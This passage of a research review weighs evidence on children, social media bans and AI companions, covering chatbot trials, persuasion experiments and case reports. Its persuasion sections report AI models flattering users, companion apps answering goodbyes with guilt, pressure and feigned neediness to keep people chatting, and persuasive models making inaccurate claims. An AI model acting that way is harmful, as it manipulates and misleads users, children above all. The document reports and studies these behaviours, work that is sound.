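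Researchers sometimes correct for weak compliance by dividing the average effect by the share of people affected. That would be risky here because the law may also have affected children who kept their accounts. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, which might ease the pressure to join in. More parents were unaware that their child was using social media (33%, up from 23%), so some children may be less likely to tell their parents when something goes wrong.

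Weak compliance can also change how the ban affects each child. A boy who loses Snapchat while his friends keep it is left out, like the isolated teenagers in the British pilots, although the law promised to put all children his age in the same position. Better enforcement could increase both the number of children affected and the effect on each child. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that eSafety is investigating five platforms and that the government plans to double the maximum fine. Both Australian studies include 12-month surveys scheduled for around the end of 2026. A separate evaluation of Britain's restrictions will draw on two decades of data, according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026).

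Some children in Australia seem to have moved their social lives elsewhere. The share who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 41% to 52%, and online gaming also increased. Neither study found a shift to chatbots. The regulator's survey found no significant change in how often children used them. In the *BMJ* study, 23 to 40% of adolescents, depending on age, thought they were spending less time with AI companions, while 8 to 12% thought they were spending more. This is only mildly reassuring, because children who still have TikTok have little need to replace it.

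## Experiments that assign or withdraw chatbots

Trials of social media usually take it away from people who have used it for years. Because chatbots are newer, researchers can also give one to people who have never had a companion and see what changes. Most of the volunteers have been adults. The experimental evidence on children is thinner and less direct, and comes from ratings of written conversations, trials of therapy chatbots that mostly enrolled young adults, and one company's decision to stop under-18s from chatting freely with its characters.

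### Adults who chatted every day

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned participants to choose their own topics, receive a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or receive a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). The participants' average age was 40, and 72% had never used an AI companion.

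Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The researchers pointed out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

In the trial's most quoted result, participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the first measurement. But the trial did not randomise how long people talked, so this part of it is effectively a small cohort study, with the same weaknesses as the cohort studies of social media. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano noted when they reviewed the trial for their own study, described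 below.

The randomly assigned conditions seem to have mattered little. Participants with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference and found that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who talked for the same amount of time. However, this adjustment compares typical voice users with text users who are keener than most of their group. If keen users tend to be lonelier anyway, the adjustment makes voice look better than it is. In another version of the abstract, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

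This null result helps interpret the surveys, in which people who used chatbots for company had poorer mental health than people who used them to learn. If personal conversations caused the difference, assigning people to personal topics should have made them clearly worse off. Even in the March version, they were only very slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, and they were less dependent on the chatbot. This favours the theory of compensatory use, in which distress precedes chatbot use. But a five-minute conversation about what one is grateful for is milder than an evening spent confiding in a companion.

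In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

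The one difference between the groups was that Replika users were more likely, after one week and again after two, to say they wanted someone to talk to, support or company. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would fit the theory that chatbots lead users back to human company. But the questions did not specify human company, and the same answers could mean that Replika left people feeling that they lacked company.

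Participants who saw Replika as more human were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, with a correlation of about 0.7 by the last day. Their scores on the longer questionnaire about their social lives showed no such link. Perhaps Replika changed something the questionnaire did not cover, or people who liked Replika gave it too much credit.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had carried on playing, while 22% of the Replika users said they had carried on chatting. By this measure, the games were more habit-forming. This is good evidence that companions don't hook most people who try them, but it is weaker evidence about compulsive use, since many people do a puzzle every morning and could easily stop. The volunteers had also been paid to try Replika, whereas most companion users seek one out. Six of the 65 Replika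 users who responded were still chatting, and the survey did not establish whether any of them found it hard to stop.

Companions do better in experiments that measure loneliness right after a chat. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness fell after each session and was significantly lower than in the control group on four of the seven days, but the drop shrank over the week. In a later review, De Freitas describes the benefit as short-term relief that does not build up across sessions. This is compatible with the 21-day trial, because a person can feel better after every chat and still be as lonely as before after three weeks.

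Talking to a person may work better. De Freitas describes a trial in which texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a companion. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In a separate six-week trial with college students, a companion designed to support wellbeing improved students' mood and sense of connection to their university, compared with students who did not receive it.

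There is some evidence that daily use creates attachment. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial in which 89 adults talked to a chatbot about their lives and feelings for ten minutes a day. They became more attached to it, but not more dependent on it. Five weeks at ten minutes a day is little time to become dependent, and a teenager who talks to a companion until midnight uses it far more than these adults did.

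### What children thought of a warm chatbot and a plain one

Assigning Replika to a 12-year-old for three weeks would be hard to justify, since its makers say it is for adults only. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by having 284 children aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, read matched warm and plain versions of a chatbot's advice to a pupil, in random order. In the warm version, which the researchers called "relational", the chatbot promises the pupil, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the plain version, which they called "transparent", it points out that it is an AI.

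The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The ratings do not strongly support the abstract's claim that children found the two styles "similarly helpful". The difference in helpfulness was larger than the difference in trust, which the researchers treated as real. They discounted the difference in helpfulness because its P value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the styles were equally helpful) was 0.082, above the usual limit of 0.05.

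That P value is surprisingly high, because each child rated both chatbots, which makes the comparison precise. As a rough check, a simple test on the published averages and spreads gives a P value of about 0.002, even under the least favourable assumption about how a child's two ratings are related. The discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers' model adjusted for characteristics such as age. The children appear to have found the warm chatbot somewhat more helpful, although the researchers had tried to make the advice equally good.

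Kim and colleagues hoped that a transparent style would reduce attachment without making a chatbot less supportive. If children find the transparent version less helpful, some may stop using it and look for a warmer one. Besides admitting that it was a machine, the transparent chatbot was more formal, never said "I" and kept its distance. Testing a third chatbot that was friendly, admitted being an AI and made no promises would show which of these features children disliked.

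When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 67% of the children chose the relational one, 14% chose the transparent one, and 19% liked both equally. These figures leave out 27 children who wanted neither and four who were unsure. Including them lowers the share choosing the relational chatbot to about 60%. Parents were more cautious on their children's behalf, but 53% also preferred the relational style, while 29% preferred the transparent one.

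The children who preferred the relational chatbot scored about 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations worse on anxiety, stress and family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one. Depression did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues describe the first group as socially and emotionally vulnerable, which is a little misleading. On a scale where the average American child scores 50 for anxiety, they scored 51, while the few children who preferred the transparent chatbot scored 45. On anxiety, at least, children who like a warm chatbot seem to be fairly ordinary, and those who prefer a plain one are unusually calm. (The first group did score about 56 for stress.)

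The most important limitation is that the children never chatted with either bot. They read somebody else's conversation as part of a survey that took about 15 minutes. A child who likes a promise when reading it might tire of hearing it after a week, or might come to depend on it. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people felt a stronger bond after a week of talking to a relational chatbot than after a week with a less personal one, so the first impression may last. Their own experiment did not measure changes in the children's mood, friendships or behaviour.

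### Chatbots built for therapy

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots that researchers and clinicians designed for treatment. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials in adolescents and young adults. Across the 21 trials that measured mental distress and reported enough data, people who used a chatbot were on average 0.35 standard deviations less distressed afterwards than people in the control groups. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less distressed than a randomly chosen control participant about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had no effect. The effect was similar for anxiety and slightly larger for depression, but the chatbots did not significantly increase positive feelings.

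An effect of 0.35 is respectable for something cheap that is available at night, but it depends heavily on the comparison. Chatbots did better than a waiting list or an e-book, but not significantly better than active alternatives such as usual treatment. This could mean that they work about as well as ordinary care, or that any structured attention helps. In more than half of the trials, over 20% of the chatbot group dropped out, which can make chatbots look more effective than they are if the people who found them useless left first.

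The review provides less evidence about children than its title suggests. Feng and colleagues defined adolescents and young adults as people aged 15 to 39, and a trial could qualify if its participants' average age was in that range. The review also covers mostly older technology. Eighteen of the chatbots followed fixed rules, ten selected their replies from a prepared collection, and only three used generative AI, the kind in ChatGPT and Character.AI. The estimated effect of generative chatbots on depression was potentially large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

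A chatbot with prepared replies can't improvise a romance or start affirming a paranoid belief. Most of the chatbots in the review delivered cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts, and many offered mindfulness exercises. Eighteen had safety measures such as crisis hotlines or access to a professional. Users' most common complaint was that the conversations were rigid and repetitive, which is a drawback in therapy but also makes a chatbot easier to stop using. A consumer companion has no course of exercises to finish, and its maker usually wants the user to return.

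The purpose of the chatbot may also explain why the results on heavier use differ. In some of the therapy trials, people who used the chatbot more improved more, including in loneliness, whereas in the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who talked for longer ended up lonelier. Neither result shows that the amount of use caused the outcome, because participants in both cases decided how much to chat. Motivated patients may do more exercises and recover faster, and lonely people may talk for longer when the conversation has no set end.

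Trials of newer therapy apps are scarce. In *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026) searched for studies of people aged 11 to 24 and found five. Only two were randomised, and their participants were about 20 years old on average. One compared 75 people who used a time-management app with or without its chatbot, which isolates what the chatbot adds. The other tested a chatbot inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with 657 participants. This chatbot is the closest of the five to a consumer companion because it is meant to provide emotional company rather than treatment, but the researchers compared it only with a waiting list.

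The only study that focused on school-age children followed 116 Americans aged 10 to 18 who used Alongside, an app that combines fixed rules with Anthropic's Claude model. The app screens for signs of crisis, and people oversee it. The study had no comparison group, so any improvement in how the children felt after three months could have come from the app or from something else, such as the end of a bad school term.

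None of the five studies systematically measured harm. Høgsdal and colleagues warn that the absence of reported harm may only mean that nobody looked for it. Asking every participant about dependence, lost sleep and distressing replies would add a few minutes to a trial. It would also make therapy apps easier to compare with companions, whose harms researchers have studied much more than their benefits.

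### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s

In late 2025 Character.AI, which lets people chat with millions of characters created by other users, withdrew its chatbots from minors on a scale that no researcher could have arranged. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company announced on 29 October that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety. In the weeks between, the company limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to reduce the limit gradually, as reported in *Character.AI bans under-18 users from chatbot conversations* (2025). It also planned to offer teenagers tools for creative work instead, such as making videos.

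Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how the company would check ages. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children who lost an AI companion too abruptly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide.

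Some evidence supports the concern about sudden loss. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew a companion, including Character.AI's ban. For 19 of these, they used software to classify about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used three unrelated forums, including one about films, to account for general shifts in mood online. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a disruption, and the language of grief became more intense. Distress tended to rise more when users lost a feature that sustained the relationship. On several measures, it also tended to rise more when the company gave users no help with the transition.

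These are averages across many events, so they do not show what happened after the Character.AI ban. Reddit posts also rarely reveal a user's age. The people who post after a companion disappears are likely to be the most upset, and the average distress in a forum's posts can rise because calmer members have stopped posting. Two weeks is too short to show whether users recovered, or whether some were better off by spring.

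The clearest example of withdrawal involving young children is Moxie, a companion robot for 5-to-10-year-olds. Its maker shut down after a funding round collapsed, and Do and colleagues cite research documenting children's distress at losing it. The company gave notice and released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. Advance notice generally seems to help. In an experiment that Do and colleagues also cite, people felt less loss when researchers warned them before ending a conversation with an AI, particularly if they were strongly attached to it.

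Nobody seems to have a reliable count of where Character.AI's younger users went. Some probably stayed. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the platform, notes that signing up with a false age is easy and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Others left over privacy. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user of a companion platform who quit when asked to verify their face, for fear of being hacked or identified. Other posters in the same study objected that many teenagers used companions for comfort and creative writing, and proposed restricting sexual content instead of closing chat entirely. People who felt that way might well have moved to another companion or to ChatGPT.

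These movements make the ban harder to use as a natural experiment. As with Australia's age limit for social media, the average effect could be close to zero if many teenagers returned with a false age or moved to another companion, even if stopping made a real difference to the teenagers who stopped.

A better study would follow individuals. Users who had just turned 18 kept their access, so they could serve as a comparison group for those who were still 17. The monitored devices that Maheux and colleagues studied would be especially useful because they record a child's chatbot use regardless of the age the child has given. The records could show whether a child who used Character.AI every night in October 2025 had switched to another chatbot by January. Measuring changes in mood with a short survey would require data from before the ban, which is hard to reconstruct a year later. Also,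 because Character.AI reduced the permitted hours gradually, there was no single day when everyone's access changed.

A second withdrawal may follow. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on 12 October that it had filed for bankruptcy protection and was looking for a buyer. It expected the sale process to finish by the end of November or early December, and said it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. A closure would remove access for everyone, including teenagers who gave false ages, but users just over 18 could no longer serve as the comparison group. Users can download their data, so before any closure researchers could ask young adults, and teenagers with a parent's consent, to donate those files and answer questions about their mood.

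## Experiments on persuasion: how far chatbots can move beliefs and behaviour

Trials of companions mostly measure how users feel. Other experiments, almost all on adults, measure whether a chatbot changes what people believe or do. A chatbot can do this in three ways. It can argue for a view it has been instructed to promote, as a political campaign's chatbot would. It can strengthen what users already think by agreeing with them. And a companion can keep users talking after they have tried to leave. Researchers have tested deliberate argument most thoroughly, but children probably encounter agreement much more often, because ordinary assistants tend to agree without being told to.

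### Arguing for a political view

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points.

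Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Extra training also helped, raising the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that know a lot about a child, although the tailoring used details such as age and politics, which are much less intimate than what a teenager might tell a companion.

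The more persuasive models were also less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more convincing. The errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

Other teams have found less benefit from some of these techniques. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the same instruction about facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's team, with a much larger sample, found conversation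 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

Chatbots can now persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. This advantage is recent. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 older experiments, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and people were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour.

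The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

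Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the study with debaters, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The remaining effect is small, but it came from brief conversations, and a child may talk to the same chatbot every day.

Chatbots can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions, which required entering a name and email address on another website. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. It may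 therefore be easier for a chatbot to get people to act on an existing inclination than to change their minds. However, signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk, and the researchers did not test anything riskier.

Effects in a real election campaign were smaller. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which chatbots moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the shift remained a month later. People presumably had firmer views about Donald Trump than about most of the 707 British issues. According to *Nature*'s press release, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

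### Agreeing with the user

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user rather than promoting a position of its own. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

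The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 800 American adults discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the chatbot affirmed their actions about as readily as commercial models do. Afterwards, those participants rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In two further experiments, 1,605 adults imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger in these experiments, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's.

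Both groups received advice, so the comparison does not show how much flattery changes what people would have thought on their own. The less agreeable chatbot may have caused some of the difference by making people more contrite. The study also measured what people intended to do, which is weaker evidence than an actual apology. The result is still worrying because the effect appeared after so little exposure and in discussions of an ordinary problem. A 13-year-old who has fallen out with a friend might well ask a chatbot who was right.

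A machine-like reply had about the same effect as a warm one, so the plain style that Kim and colleagues tested on children would probably not prevent this harm. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made no difference either. The effects were stronger in participants who considered the adviser objective, which is concerning if children believe that a computer has no reason to take sides.

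In the paper's 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or their point of view. Yet participants rated these replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A child who gets one-sided advice from a chatbot may therefore find it especially helpful.

### Goodbyes that prolong the chat

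De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app and counted the replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. These made up 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none.

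The often-quoted figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used these tactics. Including Flourish, which used none, lowers it to 31%. The audit cannot show whether companies designed the replies or the models learned them from romantic fiction, but Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such tactics.

The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and said whether it would make them want to stop using the app.

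| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time in the chat | More inclined to quit the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | – |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | No |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | No |
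| Begs, and claims to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | Yes |

The most effective manipulative reply to a goodbye kept people chatting less than a minute and a half longer than the polite reply did, so the paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger than it was when it reports that such replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". The researchers also told participants to say goodbye, so participants had not chosen when to leave. But people did not hold the most effective reply against the app, so complaints and cancellations may not discourage companies from using it.

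Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Many replied out of politeness, including one who offered to come back after 8 pm. Guilt explained none of the effect, but participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes. De Freitas argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable to appeals from a companion that seems needy, because their self-control is still developing. This is plausible, but the experiments tested only adults.

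The tactic also requires the user to say goodbye, so a child who just closes the app will never see the reply. In the three sets of real conversations the researchers examined, people said goodbye in only 12 to 23% of chats, though more often in long ones.

### Children, robots and voice assistants

The best-known experiment on whether children follow machines predates modern language models. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked people to judge the lengths of lines while three small robots gave their own answers, sometimes all giving the same wrong answer. Children aged 7 to 9 were right 87% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the robots. About three quarters of the mistakes they made with the robots matched the robots' answer. Adults went along with a group of people who gave wrong answers, but not with the robots.

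This is the clearest evidence that children may be more susceptible to machines than adults are. But the study involved only 43 children, and three robots in a room create group pressure that one chatbot on a phone does not. Another 2018 study, *My Doll Says It's OK*, suggests the influence has limits. A talking doll swayed children's judgements about whether certain acts were wrong, but did not get them to disobey an instruction.

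Young children are selective about when they believe machines. Judith Danovitch and Reem Alzahabi (2013) found that preschoolers preferred a computer that had been accurate to one that had made mistakes. Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) found that children considered a voice assistant a better source for facts than for personal matters. Rebecca Stower and colleagues (2024) showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a person and a robot naming objects. When both had been accurate, the children tended to prefer the robot as a source of new names. The robot followed a script and did not use a language model.

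The mistakes in such experiments are usually obvious to the child, such as a machine calling a ball a shoe. A chatbot's mistakes are more likely to concern things the child asked about because they did not know them. That a 5-year-old rejects a robot that misnames a ball is therefore weak evidence about whether a 12-year-old can detect an invented statistic. Adults mostly failed to detect inaccurate claims in the experiment with debaters, and children are unlikely to do better.

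*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes research on behaviour in which adolescents made riskier decisions after exposure to avatars that encouraged risk, and fewer risky decisions when the avatars discouraged it. This kind of influence could therefore be used to protect teenagers as well as harm them. However, the findings may not apply to a companion that a teenager has confided in for months, which is quite different from an avatar in an experiment.

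### Adverts, influencers and feeds

Children learn to recognise adverts before they fully understand their purpose. In a Dutch study of 8-to-12-year-olds, Esther Rozendaal and colleagues (2010) found that children recognised television advertising about as well as adults by the age of 9 or 10, but at 12 still understood its intent to sell and persuade less well than adults. Online advertising is harder to spot. In 2016 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that only 24% of 8-to-11-year-olds and 38% of 12-to-15-year-olds who used search engines recognised the paid results on a Google page, even though these were labelled. A chatbot could recommend a product in the middle of a friendly answer without labelling it as an advert.

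Influencers can affect what children do as well as what they think. Anna Coates and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 176 children aged 9 to 11 to view social media pages of popular video bloggers. Children who saw the bloggers with unhealthy snacks then ate about 25% more than children who saw them with non-food products. This is better evidence about persuasion in children than any so far on chatbots, though the study measured only one snack, eaten straight afterwards.

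For adults, conversation appears more persuasive than advertising. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. In a more direct comparison by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for giving immigrants without legal status cheaper college fees by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a campaign video. However, the video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot conversation contained over 600 words of argument, so the video may have been just as effective per minute.

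Social media has a large advantage over chatbots in reach. A feed can show a child hundreds of posts in an evening without being asked, while researchers paid the adults in the chatbot experiments to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues think differences in exposure may matter more for mass persuasion than differences in persuasiveness. But reach alone does not guarantee influence. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some adults' Facebook and Instagram feeds from algorithmic to chronological order. After three months, they found no significant change in political attitudes.

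Social media and chatbots can both tailor messages to individuals. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) notes that social media made such targeting possible on a large scale, although researchers have disputed how well it works. The small gain from personalisation in the 2025 experiments suggests that targeting is not the main reason to worry about chatbots. Their tendency to agree with users is a greater concern, because a flattering reply appeals to a user even if the company knows only what they have just typed.

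### Whether the adult results apply to children

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that children's stage of development may make them more susceptible to persuasive and affirming chatbots. They cite guidance from psychologists and UNICEF rather than experiments that compare age groups. There are good reasons to expect larger effects in children, but also some to expect smaller ones.

One reason to expect larger effects on children is that they tend to know less. In the study with debaters, AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat greater among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). Most 12-year-olds know less about housing policy than most adults and are worse at checking sources. They may also have fewer settled opinions and so be easier to persuade. But an opinion that changes easily may change again after a talk with a friend or parent.

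Unsettled views also change the effect of sycophancy, though less obviously. A chatbot has little to agree with if a child has no opinion, but if a girl wonders aloud whether her friends secretly dislike her, an agreeable reply could turn a passing worry into a belief. Cheng and colleagues studied adults with an average age of 38, most of whom had decades of experience with apologising.

The strongest reason to expect smaller effects in children is that AI persuades adults partly by giving them a lot to read. Six replies of 294 words total more than 1,700, which many 10-year-olds would not finish. Hearing the replies instead would not solve this, because speech is much slower than text on a screen. But when the researchers slowed AI to human speed, it still matched trained debaters, so slower delivery would reduce the effect without removing it.

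Distrust of machines could also protect children. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites earlier findings that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. The youngest children seem to have little of this distrust, since they preferred the robot's answers. Teenagers may be more sceptical, but those who confide in chatbots are probably not the most sceptical.

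Orchinik and Rand tested whether a warning could make people usefully wary of a persuasive chatbot. Before 3,208 American adults talked to a chatbot that would argue against their views, some read a short warning that people can instruct such models to persuade and that the models' answers may be one-sided. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half without significantly lowering participants' general trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues found no benefit from disclosing that a reply came from an AI, perhaps because the disclosure identified the source without explaining its purpose.

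Warnings may not work as well on children as on adults. In a second snack experiment, Coates and colleagues showed 9-to-11-year-olds an influencer's video with a notice that it was an advert. Those children ate 41% more of the advertised snack than children who had watched a video that wasn't about food. The notice did not protect them, and it may have drawn their attention to the snack. A child needs to understand why an advertiser's motives matter before a warning about them can help, and many 12-year-olds are still learning this. A 16-year-old might respond more like the adults, but Orchinik and Rand have not tested their warning on anyone that young.

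## Case reports, court records and company documents

The evidence on the most serious harms comes from inquests, lawsuits and doctors' reports, because nobody can run an experiment on whether a product contributes to a child's death. A single case can show that a harm is possible, and sometimes the order of events. A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose what it knew. But one case cannot show how often the harm happens, or what would have happened to the same child without the product.

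The missing rate matters because many distressed people use these products. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, adults and teenagers combined. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on them, some would have died by suicide soon afterwards. A death that follows such a conversation is a good reason to investigate, but the timing alone does not show that the chatbot contributed.

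### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. An English inquest establishes how a person died and cannot hold anyone liable. To name something as a cause of her death, the coroner, Andrew Walker, had to find that it had probably made more than a trivial contribution.

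Walker concluded in September 2022 that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, according to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day. The Independent quotes his finding that the content had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He also found that algorithms had supplied some of the material without her requesting it, according to the BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict*.

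STV News' *Schoolgirl Molly Russell died from 'negative effects of online content'* reports that Meta's witness, Elizabeth Lagone, thought it had been safe for Molly to see posts that her family considered encouragement to suicide. Pinterest's witness admitted that its site was "not safe" when Molly used it.

Depression may have drawn Molly to these posts, and the posts may then have deepened it. Researchers struggle to separate these two effects using surveys, but the coroner did not need to because his test allows for both. He also did not have to decide whether she would have lived if she had never opened Instagram.

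### What Meta's own research found

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal research to *The Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Many people repeated the figure without that condition, as a third of all girls. Facebook replied that it had asked about 12 difficulties, and that for all except body image, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sides relied on girls' own beliefs about how the app affected them, and people are not very good at judging this.

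A project called Mercury came closer to testing cause and effect. According to court filings by people suing Meta, which became public in November 2025, the company's researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed. Participants' expectations could have influenced their answers, as in other trials of this kind. Published experiments have since found small benefits from leaving Facebook, so Mercury adds little to what is known about the size of the effect and is more useful as evidence of what Meta had been told.

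Another experiment, Project Daisy, hid the number of likes. Platformer reports that Meta ran it after research linked getting fewer likes with worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. State attorneys general alleged that Meta expected hiding likes to cost it 1% of advertising revenue and then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long said the results were inconclusive.

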